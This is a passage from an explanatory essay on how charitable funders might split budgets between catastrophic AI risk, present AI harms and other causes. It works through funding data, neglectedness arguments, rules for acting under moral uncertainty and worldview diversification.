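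Work on present AI harms has better prospects in the second society than under any of the formulas above. Once the specialised projects are funded, a public agency that can find and correct faults in today's AI systems might be one of the next-best protections against a catastrophe. Greaves and Tarsney don't discuss that case, and a longtermist would still have to show that the agency would reduce the risk more than better schools would.

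### What a field can absorb

Returns don't always diminish smoothly, because a field can run out of people able to use the money. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported "more promising projects than there are people to work on them" and named staff time as the main limit on the organization's own growth.

A hard limit on how much money a field can use affects the collapse argument very differently from a gradual decline in returns. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion and the field can use only $700 million. The other $300 million would achieve nothing there, even when multiplied by 4 × 10¹³, so the limit frees that money at any benefit ratio. Logarithmic returns free $250,000 at the smallest of the three ratios.

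The limit has to be nearly absolute, though. If the extra money still did a thousandth as much good as before, a ratio of 4,000 would fall to 4 and AI safety would keep the whole budget. A longtermist funder also has several other uses for money that its favourite field can't absorb:

- It can pay to raise the limit. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and for salaries high enough to attract talented people.
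- It can save the money until the field has grown. Coefficient Giving sees a cost in waiting, because organisations take time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.
- It can move to the next far-future cause. On Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of 10¹⁸ future lives, spending on health systems against pandemics does 8,000 times as much good as bednets.

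On the restricted estimate, bednets come out slightly ahead, so the surplus could go to people alive now, but it would go to bednets first. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the benefits of the best near-term projects grow in proportion to spending even at very large sums, so on their figures nothing would be left for auditing hiring software. A funder who wanted the surplus to reach present AI harms would need a separate reason to spend it on AI.

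Nobody knows how close AI safety is to the limit of what it can responsibly use. PierreChuzeville (2026) built a model, in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, in which the OpenAI Foundation and the founders of the AI company Anthropic turn some of their shares into cash. In the base case, the money available for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion. The unused money reaches about $20 billion by 2032, and the field catches up a year later.

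The model rests on one forum user's assumptions, and current funding plans are already hard to reconcile with it. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety work in 2026, which is more than the whole field could use in 2028 under the model. Some of those commitments cover several years, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Even so, either the field can absorb more than the model implies or funders are about to waste a lot of money.

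Forecasts of the coming wealth vary just as much. In a July 2026 conversation that the magazine Asterisk published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $40 billion, or about five Gates Foundations. He stressed that the figure depends on the value of two volatile companies. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replied that rich people have tended to give away only 1% or 1.5% a year, which would make it $4 billion to $6 billion. These sums are for all causes, and AI safety would get only part of them. (Asterisk receives funding from Coefficient Giving.)

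Berger wants donors with money available now to spend it faster, partly because fewer cost-effective gaps may remain once the new money arrives. For a funder who prioritizes neglected problems, this forecast is also a reason to look beyond work on catastrophic AI risk, since others may soon fund it.

Established charities seem to have less trouble with large gifts. Fortune (2026) reports that MacKenzie Scott has given existing non-profits more than $26 billion since 2019. That example is not about AI, but a civil rights group that already employs lawyers and investigators could probably expand its work on biased software sooner than a new research institute could find its first 50 alignment researchers. Tractability might therefore favour present harms in a year when AI safety had more money than people to use it.

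### Whether catastrophic AI risk is still neglected

Greaves and MacAskill's evidence of neglect is out of date. In 2021 they wrote that Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with advanced AI as a key focus, and that it spent less than $30 million a year on it. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

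The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, going by the sum of their entries. (Manifund runs a website where donors fund projects in public.) The 2026 total is uncertain. It includes $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which hasn't published a list of its AI grants, and $200 million for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, based on a target that Longview has since removed from its website. It also counts some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and includes some that isn't for catastrophic risk, since the OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers AI's effects on young people.

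The total also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, as well as most government money. For example, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a £27 million fund for alignment research with companies and foundations. The total could plausibly be off by several hundred million dollars in either direction, but that wouldn't change the trend.

If the benefit ratio was 4,000 at $100 million a year, with logarithmic returns it would have fallen to about 216 at $1.85 billion, which still leaves AI safety far ahead of bednets. For a funder who counts only people alive today and puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%, the ratio was 16, and the same growth would reduce it to about 0.9, making bednets slightly better. The starting point of $100 million is only an assumption, and returns may have improved because researchers can now study powerful AI systems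 that didn't exist in 2021. But a funder who based the case for AI safety on present lives and neglectedness in 2021 can't assume it still holds in 2026.

Defenders can reply that $1.85 billion is still very little. It is about 0.3% of the $617 billion that, according to PierreChuzeville, Americans gave to charity in 2025. Even a fast-growing cause can be small compared with the damage it's meant to prevent.

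The neglectedness reply also requires that somebody else is funding work on present AI harms, and the figures for that funding are much less complete. General budgets for civil rights, consumer protection, labour law and privacy fund much of the relevant work, and nobody labels it as spending on AI. The clearest figures come from coalitions of American foundations. In November 2023, ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025, a partly overlapping group launched Humanity AI, with $500 million over five years.

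Spread evenly, the second pledge comes to $100 million a year, about an eighteenth of what the funders in Manifund's list expect to spend in 2026. Humanity AI also supports work on education and culture, so only part of its money is for the harms critics have in mind. Regulators and courts also spend an unknown amount on these harms, since they enforce laws against fraud and discrimination whether or not the culprit used AI. The comparison is too rough to prove that present harms receive less in total, but it does show that a funder can't assume they receive more.

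Critics can therefore use the neglectedness reply against the people who offer it. If a cause deserves priority because few others fund it, then present harms may deserve priority too. Suppose work on present harms receives $100 million and work on catastrophic risk receives $1.85 billion. A $1 million grant increases funding for present harms by 1% and funding for catastrophic risk by about 0.05%. If the problems are equally important and tractable, the grant does about 18 times as much good against present harms, and the foundation that sent its whole $500 million to catastrophic risk should now send it all to present harms instead.

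A longtermist won't accept that the problems are equally important, and an 18-fold advantage counts for little against a benefit ratio of 40 million. But a funder who reasons this way is relying on the size of the future and hardly at all on neglectedness. A funder who really leaves present harms to others because others are paying should be able to say roughly how much they spend, and how low that spending would have to fall before the funder stepped in.

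## Moral uncertainty and the rules for acting on it

A funder could also admit that longtermism might be wrong. A foundation with serious doubts about longtermism shouldn't spend as if it were certainly right, but whether some of the money should therefore go to people alive today depends on how the foundation combines the moral theories it is unsure about. Philosophers have proposed several rules for combining them, and the one they discuss most requires giving every dollar to AI safety.

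Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend on AI safety and bednets. It accepts Greaves and MacAskill's factual estimates, including a 0.1% risk of an AI catastrophe and 10¹⁸ future lives, but it can't decide between two theories about whose lives count:

- **The longtermist theory** counts everyone who may ever live. A dollar for AI safety then does 40 million times as much good as a dollar for bednets. The foundation is 10% confident in this theory.
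- **The present-people theory** counts only people alive today. A dollar for AI safety then does about a third as much good as a dollar for bednets. The foundation is 90% confident in this one.

Philosophers call these degrees of confidence credences.

### Following the likeliest theory

The simplest rule is to act on whichever theory seems most likely to be true. The foundation would then spend the whole $100 million on bednets.

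MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reject this rule, partly because its results depend on how people count theories. Suppose the foundation notices that the present-people theory comes in ten versions, which differ slightly in how much priority they give to the worst off. All ten favour bednets, and the foundation has 9% credence in each. The longtermist theory, at 10%, is now the most likely, so a foundation following the rule would move its whole budget to AI safety, even though it is as confident as before that bednets are better. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, would count two versions as one theory only if the decision-maker is certain never to face a choice on which the versions disagree. But moral views differ in so many small ways that, if theories were counted like this, hardly anyone would have more than a tiny credence in any of them.

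The foundation could avoid this problem by choosing the option most likely to be right. Bednets have a 90% chance of being right however it counts the versions. But this rule still ignores the stakes. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who can seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. This person is 51% confident that causing harm is no worse than allowing it, in which case refusing would be a minor mistake. If causing harm is worse, going ahead would be gravely wrong. Most of us would think it reckless to go ahead because of a two-point difference in confidence.

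Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty should change what anyone does. Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, argues that if morality requires an action, you should do it even if you think there is a small chance that it is deeply wrong. Otherwise, she says, people convinced of a false moral view would have an excuse for what they did. On her account, the foundation should follow longtermism if it is true and ignore it if it is false. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, find this kind of answer "singularly unhelpful" to people who don't know which theory is true, and a foundation with a budget to approve is in that position.

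### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues propose treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. They call the strength of the reasons for an option its choiceworthiness. Under their proposal, the foundation should calculate each option's expected choiceworthiness as it would an expected value, with moral theories in place of outcomes and credences in those theories in place of probabilities.

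If a dollar for bednets is worth 1 unit on both theories, the results per dollar are:

- AI safety: 0.1 × 40,000,000 + 0.9 × 1/3 = about 4,000,000 units.
- Bednets: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1 unit.

AI safety gets the whole budget. The two causes would tie at the credence *p* that solves *p* × 40,000,000 + (1 − *p*)/3 = 1, which is about 1.7 in 100 million. A foundation that was 99.99999% sure that only present people count would still give everything to AI safety. With Greaves and MacAskill's smallest benefit ratio, 4,000, the tie would come at a credence of about 1 in 6,000.

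Moral uncertainty strengthens the collapse argument if a funder maximises expected choiceworthiness. Critics then only need to show that the funder can't rule longtermism out, so being unconvinced by longtermism isn't enough reason for it to reject premise 1.

The case for the rule is quite strong. One objection is that it makes no sense to speak of the chance that a moral theory is true, because moral truths, unlike the weather, couldn't have been otherwise. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the thousandth digit of pi couldn't have been otherwise either, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. They also describe a woman who thinks it would be wrong to eat a chicken if chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, which is a question of fact, or about what makes something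 a person, which is a question of value. It would be strange if she had to find out which it was before deciding whether to eat chicken.

A foundation's doubts about the far future can be mixed in the same way. If it isn't sure that digital minds would matter, the doubt may be about whether they would be conscious, whether consciousness is what matters, or both. The foundation would need a good reason to multiply the value at stake by its confidence when the doubt is about whether they would be conscious, but do something else when the doubt is about whether consciousness is what matters.

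Under this rule, a small credence in a view isn't always enough to decide what someone should do. MacAskill and colleagues consider Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries must give away much of their income, at a time when saving a child's life cost about $3,200. If keeping the money would be ten times as bad on Singer's view as giving it away would be on the opposite view, someone with at least about 10% credence in Singer's view should give. If it would be 100 times as bad, 1% is enough. People can reasonably disagree about whether their credence is that high, but hardly anyone can claim that their credence in longtermism is below two in 100 million.

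### How one theory overpowers the others

Greaves and Ord found the same pattern in population ethics, which deals with choices that affect who will exist. The Total View ranks outcomes by total wellbeing, as total utilitarians do, and the Average View ranks them by average wellbeing. Some other theories give each additional person less weight than the last. Others count only people who exist now, or only those who will exist whatever we choose.

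As the number of possible future people grows, the Total View's case for preventing extinction grows without limit, while the case for running the risk on each of the other theories has a fixed upper limit. With enough future people, anyone who maximises expected value across the theories will therefore do what the Total View recommends, as long as they have any credence in it, a result Greaves and Ord call "overpowering".

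They also tested this with realistic numbers. They assumed that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people per century, and that people alive today can lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 if they give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing. The sacrifice is equivalent to 7 million lives, and the expected gain on the Total View is 700 million lives. The net gain is 99 times the sacrifice, so the Total View determines the choice if someone's credence in it is more than about 1% of their credence in a theory that counts only present people.

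Space settlement lets the Total View overpower other views at a much lower credence. Greaves and Ord imagine 100,000 new planets, each settled for 200,000 years by a tenth as many people as live on Earth, with half the quality of life. To start this, people on Earth must accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century. A credence of about 1 in 100 million in the Total View is then enough to favor settlement. With only ten colonies that last 1,000 years each, the credence needed is about 1 in 50.

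Critical-level theories are an exception that could reverse the conclusion. On these theories, an extra life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above some threshold, and what is at stake also grows without limit. Suppose a foundation has 5% credence in the Total View and 5% in a theory whose threshold is three times the wellbeing of a typical future person. If that wellbeing is 1 unit, each future life adds 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × (1 − 3) = −0.05 units, and the foundation should regard a large future population as very bad. Greaves and Ord think future lives would probably be better than any plausible average of the thresholds. Either way, the foundation's 90% credence in other theories has almost no effect on the answer.

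Many readers will take this as a sign that something is wrong with the rule. Greaves and Ord accept that overpowering sometimes discredits it, since nobody should set cats on fire for fun because of a minuscule credence that doing so is wonderful. But they think an honest enquirer should have at least 1% credence in the Total View or a critical-level theory, because the other theories of population ethics have serious problems too. They compare acting on such a credence to insuring a house, which people sensibly do although they will probably never make a claim. On that comparison, a foundation with 10% credence in longtermism can't dismiss the result as fanaticism. Greaves and Ord still don't consider it unreasonable to reject the rule because of overpowering, but they say anyone who does needs another rule.

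### Putting the theories on a common scale

The calculation for the foundation assumed that a dollar for bednets is worth the same on both theories. Greaves and Ord show how much depends on such assumptions. Suppose one population has 4 people with 50 units of wellbeing each, and another has 16 people with 25 each. The first is better by 25 units on the Average View, and the second is better by 200 on the Total View. With equal credence in both views, the second population has the higher expected value. But the Average View doesn't determine the size of its units. Multiplying all its values by a million leaves its ranking of populations unchanged but gives the first population the higher expected value.

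One response is to rescale the theories' scores so that no theory dominates the decision merely because its numbers are larger. The philosopher Ted Lockhart suggested range normalisation, which gives the best available option the same score on every theory and does the same for the worst. MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance normalisation, which equalises how widely each theory's scores spread around their average. They argue that this is the best way to give theories "equal say" when we have equal credence in them.

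In the foundation's case, range normalisation gives AI safety 1 and bednets 0 on the longtermist theory, and the reverse on the present-people theory. Weighted by credence, AI safety scores 0.1 and bednets 0.9. The factor of 40 million no longer affects the result, and bednets now rank above AI safety. With only two options, variance normalisation leads to the same choice.

The foundation still won't split its budget. If it gives a share *x* to AI safety, the total score is 0.1*x* + 0.9(1 − *x*), or 0.9 − 0.8*x*, which is highest when *x* is zero. With constant returns, the whole budget goes to one cause under any rule that adds up scores this way, unless the two causes tie. So the foundation makes the same choice as if it had followed the most likely theory.

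This may seem odd, since people often recommend these rules as a way to hedge. MacAskill and colleagues describe a woman, Susan, who must decide how to use a medicine without knowing whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. Two of her three options are each extremely wrong on one view, and the third is slightly wrong on both. She should choose the third, even though she is certain that it is wrong, because it is nearly as good as the best option on either view. An evenly divided budget is only half as good as the best option on the longtermist theory, and two-thirds as good on the present-people theory. With constant returns, dividing a budget has no such advantage.

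Normalisation also requires choosing which options to include. The table shows how high the foundation's credence in longtermism would have to be for AI safety to rank first.

| Options that set the scale | Method | Credence at which AI safety wins |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and bednets | Range or variance | 50% |
| The same two, and wasting the money | Range | 40% |
| The same two, and wasting the money | Variance | 43% |
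| Everything from certain extinction to certain survival | Range | 68% |

Under range normalisation, including the option of wasting the money lowers the threshold by ten points, even though nobody would seriously propose it. In the last row, saving everyone who would ever live scores 1 on the longtermist theory, and saving all 8 billion people alive today scores 1 on the present-people theory. Spending $1 billion on AI safety scores 0.00001 on both theories. Spending it on bednets scores about 0.00003 on the present-people theory and almost nothing on the longtermist one.

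MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour using only the options actually available. They admit that removing an option nobody was going to choose could then change which of the others wins. The result also depends on whether AI safety counts as one option or as 50 separate grants, unless each option has a fixed size that is divided among its parts when the option is split. MacAskill and colleagues add such sizes to their method, but someone has to choose them.

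Range normalisation can also give a small credence far too much power. Suppose someone has 1% credence that lying is always absolutely wrong, and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If both theories have the same range across all possible outcomes, one lie is as bad on the first theory as that outcome is on the second. So under range normalisation, this person shouldn't lie to a murderer even to save their family. Variance normalisation reduces this problem, because a theory that puts nearly everything at the top or bottom of its scale ends up with a narrower range.

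However, a foundation can't simply adopt normalisation to protect its spending on present people. MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalisation only for theories that have no common scale, and the foundation's two theories seem to have one. Both assign the same value to saving someone alive today and differ only on whether future people count as well. Greaves and Ord treat a very similar pair as a natural case for direct comparison. On this account, the foundation should go back to maximising expected choiceworthiness without normalising, which favours AI safety.

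Longtermism is harder to compare with a theory about rights than with one that only aims to reduce suffering among people alive today. Loi and colleagues object to adding up the worth of different people, so it isn't clear how many lives would equal one violation of the right against discrimination. The argument for normalising is therefore stronger for a funder who objects to biased hiring software because it is unjust than for one who only wants to reduce present suffering.

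### Bargaining and fixed shares

The rules considered so far produce a single ranking of the options. Bostrom (2009) instead proposed imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates negotiate. He called this "a kind of metaphor" and didn't think it was exactly right. If the delegates voted by majority, the 90% who represent the present-people theory would control the whole budget. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour a voting system in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, which gives even a small group of delegates something to trade.

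*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses a more precise model, which the mathematician John Nash developed for negotiations between people. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. For each possible deal, the model multiplies together the parties' gains over that point, and the solution is the deal with the largest product. To allow for different credences, the model raises each theory's gain to the power of the credence in that theory.

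Suppose first that each of the foundation's theories values only its own option, and that no money is spent if the negotiators disagree. If AI safety receives a share *x* of the budget, the product is:

(40,000,000 × *x*)^0.1 × (1 − *x*)^0.9.

This can be rewritten as:

40,000,000^0.1 × *x*^0.1 × (1 − *x*)^0.9.

The first term is about 5.8 whatever *x* is, so it doesn't affect which split is best. The rest of the expression is 0.63 if AI safety gets 1% of the budget, 0.72 if it gets 10%, and 0.50 if it gets half. We can find the exact maximum by taking logarithms, which gives 0.1 × ln *x* + 0.9 × ln(1 − *x*) plus a constant. This is highest when 0.1/*x* = 0.9/(1 − *x*), so the best *x* is 10%.

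If AI safety were a million times more valuable on the longtermist theory, the first term would be about four times larger for every possible split, so the best split would still be 10:90. The formula has the same form as the one for logarithmic returns, but here the returns are constant. The split comes from the rule itself, because the product becomes very small when either side gets almost nothing.

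In the original example, AI safety does a third as much good as bednets on the present-people theory, so that theory's representative loses only two-thirds of a unit for each dollar conceded. The best split is then 15:85.

The outcome also depends heavily on the disagreement point, as the next table shows for the original example.

| What happens if the negotiators disagree | AI safety's share |
|---|---|
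| The foundation spends nothing | 15% |
| A lottery weighted by credence picks one theory to control the whole budget | 10% |
| The representative of the likeliest theory decides alone | 0% |
| Last year's 50:50 budget continues | 50% |

Real negotiators usually know what will happen if the talks fail. The representatives here are imaginary, so the foundation has to invent that outcome, called the disagreement point. Depending on what it chooses, AI safety can get anything from nothing to half the budget, even if the foundation's credences stay the same.

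Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a similar problem about how many decisions to negotiate at once. Suppose a foundation has equal credence in two theories and must allocate both money and its policy team's time. The first theory values the time at 3 units and the money at 1, and the second values the time at 1 and the money at 3. Negotiating separately over each resource would split both equally, yielding 2 units on each theory. Negotiating over both together would assign the time to the first theory's cause and the money to the second's, yielding 3 units on each. Negotiating all decisions together therefore makes sense, but no foundation can list every decision it will face.

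In the 2019 abstract of "A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty", Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that maximising expected choiceworthiness was better than bargaining, though somewhat more prone to fanaticism. In the 2024 journal version, they considered it an open question whether bargaining was better than a normalised version of expected choiceworthiness.

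Harry Lloyd, a philosopher then at Yale, starts with proportional shares instead of deriving them. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, he describes a donor who has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. On his account, she should divide her donations 60:40. Each theory in effect owns its share of her resources, and the shares can then be traded. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a similar idea, in which agents representing the theories receive resources in proportion to credence and then bargain.

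Trade makes this approach more flexible than a fixed split. Suppose that funding research inside AI companies is harmful on one theory, but only slightly better than funding research at universities on the longtermist theory. The first theory's representative could offer the longtermist representative some money in exchange for a promise to fund the universities. Lloyd points out that trade therefore gives each theory more influence over the decisions that matter most by its own standards, without anyone having to compare the stakes between theories.

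### How much the choice of theories and rules matters

Neither of the foundation's theories favours work on present AI harms, since the present-people theory's representative would spend its share on bednets. Suppose the foundation instead gives 30% credence to a theory that puts stopping discrimination first, leaving 60% for the present-people theory and 10% for longtermism. With proportional shares and no trading, work on discrimination by AI systems would then receive $30 million instead of nothing. So bargaining can support an "address both" pledge only if the foundation takes seriously some theory that gives priority to the people AI systems harm.

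The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built the *Moral Parliament Tool*, software for exploring such choices. Users fill an imaginary parliament with delegates for different worldviews, each combining moral theories, values and attitudes towards risk. They then choose charitable projects and a method for dividing money between them. The methods include following a favourite theory, several voting systems and several kinds of bargaining. *Metanormative Methods*, Rethink Priorities' guide to the tool, classes following a favourite theory as "non-democratic" and voting and bargaining as "democratic".

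In one published example, the parliament must choose one kind of animal to help. Rethink Priorities reports that shrimp win under both ranked-choice voting and the Borda count, which awards points according to each delegate's ranking. Its researchers offer this as a proof of concept and call their assumptions about sentience and project size contentious. The example is not evidence about how a foundation should divide money between AI safety and other causes.

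The foundation's case is simple enough to work out by hand. The table shows the share of the budget that goes to AI safety under each of five rules as the foundation's credence in longtermism rises.

| Rule | 1% credence | 10% | 45% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest theory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Range normalisation, with wasting the money as an option | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
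| Nash bargain, with no spending if talks fail | 1.5% | 15% | 68% | 90% |
| Shares in proportion to credence | 1% | 10% | 45% | 60% |

If the foundation has 10% credence in longtermism, its choice of rule for acting under moral uncertainty affects the budget far more than any plausible change in that credence. A funder who answers the collapse argument only by saying that it is uncertain about longtermism has left out the rule it uses to set the budget.

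### A rule chosen for its result

Bargaining and proportional shares appeal to people who want a divided budget, which is also a reason to be suspicious of these rules. If a foundation first decides to fund both causes and then looks for a rule that supports this, the rule adds nothing to the case for funding both. A better argument would start from principles that people accept for other reasons and show that they lead to a split. Nash's model does this to some extent, since it wasn't designed for charities, but the foundation still has to choose the disagreement point.

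Both approaches also ignore the difference in stakes that made the simpler rules look reckless. On the longtermist theory, moving $90 million from AI safety to bednets loses 900 billion lives in expectation. Both approaches would split the money the same way if the loss were nine lives. Someone who thinks it reckless to take a 49% chance of doing something gravely wrong should at least hesitate before accepting a rule that ignores the size of the loss.

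The philosopher Andrew Sepielli has pointed out that fairness concerns how we treat people, and that nobody can wrong a theory by giving it too little influence. Defenders who answer that each theory deserves fair treatment are therefore more convincing when the theories belong to different people. Suppose nine members of a foundation's board care only about people alive today and the tenth is a longtermist. The tenth could reasonably complain about having no say over the budget for 20 years, and the other nine could complain at least as strongly if the tenth's large numbers determined the whole budget. A proportional split is a sensible way for such a board to avoid both complaints, even if it isn't the right rule for one person who is torn between the theories.

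A single funder can still adopt proportional shares in good faith, but it must accept results it doesn't like. If a 30% credence in a theory of justice means $30 million for work on present AI harms, a 5% credence in a theory that prioritizes shrimp means $5 million for shrimp. A foundation that would abandon the rule rather than fund shrimp work might still keep its promise about AI harms, but it would have to explain the promise another way.

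## Dividing a budget between worldviews

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, divided its money without first settling on a rule for moral uncertainty. In 2016, Karnofsky described its practice as worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible. For him, a worldview combines moral beliefs with beliefs about facts and method, so two people who agree that future lives matter can still hold different worldviews if one of them distrusts calculations about the distant future.

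Worldview diversification doesn't require splitting a budget equally. Karnofsky recommended it only for large funders, and he thought it made no sense for someone giving away $100,000 a year or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### Buckets with their own standards

Karnofsky set out a fuller plan in a 2018 update for Open Philanthropy. A shorter version for the public, Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, explains that staff would divide the money into "buckets" and imagine that each one belonged to a person with different values. There were three main buckets:

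- In the longtermist bucket, staff judge a grant by how much it improves the odds of a good long-term future for civilisation.
- In the near-term, human-centred bucket, they judge it by how much it improves people's lives, perhaps counting only effects that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years.
- In the near-term, animal-inclusive bucket, they look at a similar period but give most of the fish, birds and mammals they could help at least 1% of the weight of a human.

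Staff don't have to compare grants across buckets. A malaria grant must compare well with other ways of helping people soon, and it can go ahead even if a longtermist would have spent the money on AI safety. Each bucket also has its own test for whether to spend money now or save it.

Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% of available capital for the longtermist buckets. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", in practice GiveWell's recommended charities. Policy work and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year for about five years, and farm animals would get a substantial share, though Karnofsky did not specify its size. Staff would write down their preferred shares and discuss their differences, and the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

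The 50% did not come from a formula. Karnofsky argued that longtermism had the most value at stake, that the opportunities to reduce catastrophic risk were unusually good, and that other philanthropists neglected them. He held this view even though his intuitions leaned against the population ethics that best supports longtermism.

If the benefit ratio is 4,000, premise 3 of the collapse argument implies that the whole budget should go to the longtermist bucket. Under the 2018 plan, a high ratio is a reason to make that bucket larger, but the near-term buckets still get funding.

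### Reasons for dividing the money

Diminishing returns are one reason to divide a budget between worldviews. Karnofsky guessed that, beyond a certain point, spending ten times as much on a cause such as AI risk would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose a foundation takes ten worldviews seriously, and a tenth of its budget does 5 units of good if spent on the best worldview and 1 unit if spent on any of the others. An even split achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units, while spending the whole budget on the best worldview achieves only 5 × 2 = 10.

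However, if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as the others, spending everything on it would beat the even split. Karnofsky accepted that his argument from diminishing returns fails when one worldview offers opportunities that are orders of magnitude better. He thought the plausible worldviews were roughly similar in value, once he allowed for doubts about his model of expected value. So his argument assumes that premise 2 is false.

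Ajeya Cotra, who worked on these budget questions at Open Philanthropy, disagreed with him about what diminishing returns can explain. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, she said they were a good reason to fund both AI safety and biosecurity within the longtermist bucket. But they wouldn't persuade a longtermist to help people alive today. Someone who thinks the future is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present would rather save the next dollar until a chance to improve the future came up. (Cotra later led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety and now works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*.)

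Karnofsky's other argument doesn't depend on the size of the benefit ratio. One reason to prefer near-term work is distrust of radical conclusions based on speculation about the far future. If staff assign a probability to that distrust and then multiply by trillions of future lives, they are using the method in dispute, which the update for Open Philanthropy calls question-begging. This is a strong objection to premise 3, but it doesn't show that fixed shares are the right alternative.

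Karnofsky also imagined people with different values who don't yet know which of them will become rich. They might agree that whoever does will put some money into each person's favourite cause. Good Ventures compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and promise to split the winnings.

Suppose ten such people are each equally likely to get the whole fortune, and a tenth of it would do 1 unit of good for any one of their causes. By Karnofsky's estimate, the whole fortune would do 2 units for a single cause. Without an agreement, each person has a one-in-ten chance of 2 units, or 0.2 units in expectation. If they agree to share the fortune equally, each is certain of 1 unit. But if returns were constant, the whole fortune would do 10 units for a single cause, so each person could expect 1 unit either way and would gain from the agreement only if they disliked risk.

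Nobody made this agreement, so the funder has to decide who would have been part of it. An eleventh person who cared most about ending discrimination would have wanted to join. If all the causes had the same diminishing returns, including her would have reduced the good done for each of the others by only about 3%.

Cotra described a related idea she called fairness agreements. Before anyone knew how dangerous the world was, a longtermist might have offered to give up money if existential risk turned out to be tiny, in return for extra money if it turned out to be high. A funder that finds the risk surprisingly high could honour this imaginary deal by giving the longtermist bucket more money. But it is hard to decide what should count as surprising. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that it was hard to say whether there are more animals on factory farms, or more stars, than people should have expected.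 She suggested allocating perhaps a quarter of the money this way.

The remaining reasons are practical. Karnofsky wanted staff with experience in several causes in case the organisation changed its mind, and he hoped to be useful to donors with different views. He also thought that a funder whose bets were all long shots would find it hard to learn from its results. Berger gave the example of campaigns to free hens from cages in 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, another 2021 interview. Funding for these campaigns grew more than tenfold because people could see that the early ones had worked.

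This last reason could support some work on present AI harms. Researchers can test a hiring system before and after a campaign to fix it, but they can't observe the catastrophe that a safety grant prevented.

### Aversion to risk and ambiguity

Investors diversify to reduce the variance of their returns. Karnofsky rejected this reason for diversifying because Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral. He did say that making several bets would bring results closer to what staff had expected, but he saw this as a benefit mainly because it would help them judge their own record.

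A funder that wasn't risk neutral might have better grounds for splitting its budget. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes. For example, a cautious donor might multiply each possible improvement by the square of its probability, so a 50% chance counts as 25%.

Suppose this donor has $2 million for two charities. Each has an independent 50% chance of saving 200 lives per $1 million, and otherwise saves nobody.

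- If she gives everything to one charity, she has a 50% chance of saving 400 lives, which she values at 0.25 × 400 = 100.
- If she splits the money, she has a 75% chance of saving at least 200 lives and a 25% chance of saving 200 more. She values this at 0.5625 × 200 + 0.0625 × 200 = 125.

The expected number of lives saved is 200 in both cases, so a risk-neutral donor would be indifferent, while the cautious one would split the money. But if one charity saved more than 300 lives per $1 million when it succeeded, the cautious donor would also give it everything. This kind of caution supports splitting between charities that are fairly close in benefit, but the smallest benefit ratio that Greaves and MacAskill give for AI is 4,000.

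When the probabilities are tiny, caution can change which cause a donor funds. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the cautious donor would value that chance at 10,000 lives, compared with 250,000 for bednets. She would spend the whole $1 billion on bednets, so caution still wouldn't lead her to split the money.

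The calculation assumes that she cares about the difference her own money makes. If she cares instead about how well the world goes, caution has the opposite effect, because she gives extra weight to the worst outcomes and extinction is one of them. Suppose humanity has a 99.9% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, and her money raises this by 0.001 percentage points. Squaring the probabilities makes the gain about twice as large as it would be for a risk-neutral donor. The result could reverse again if she thought the worst outcomes were long futures full of suffering.

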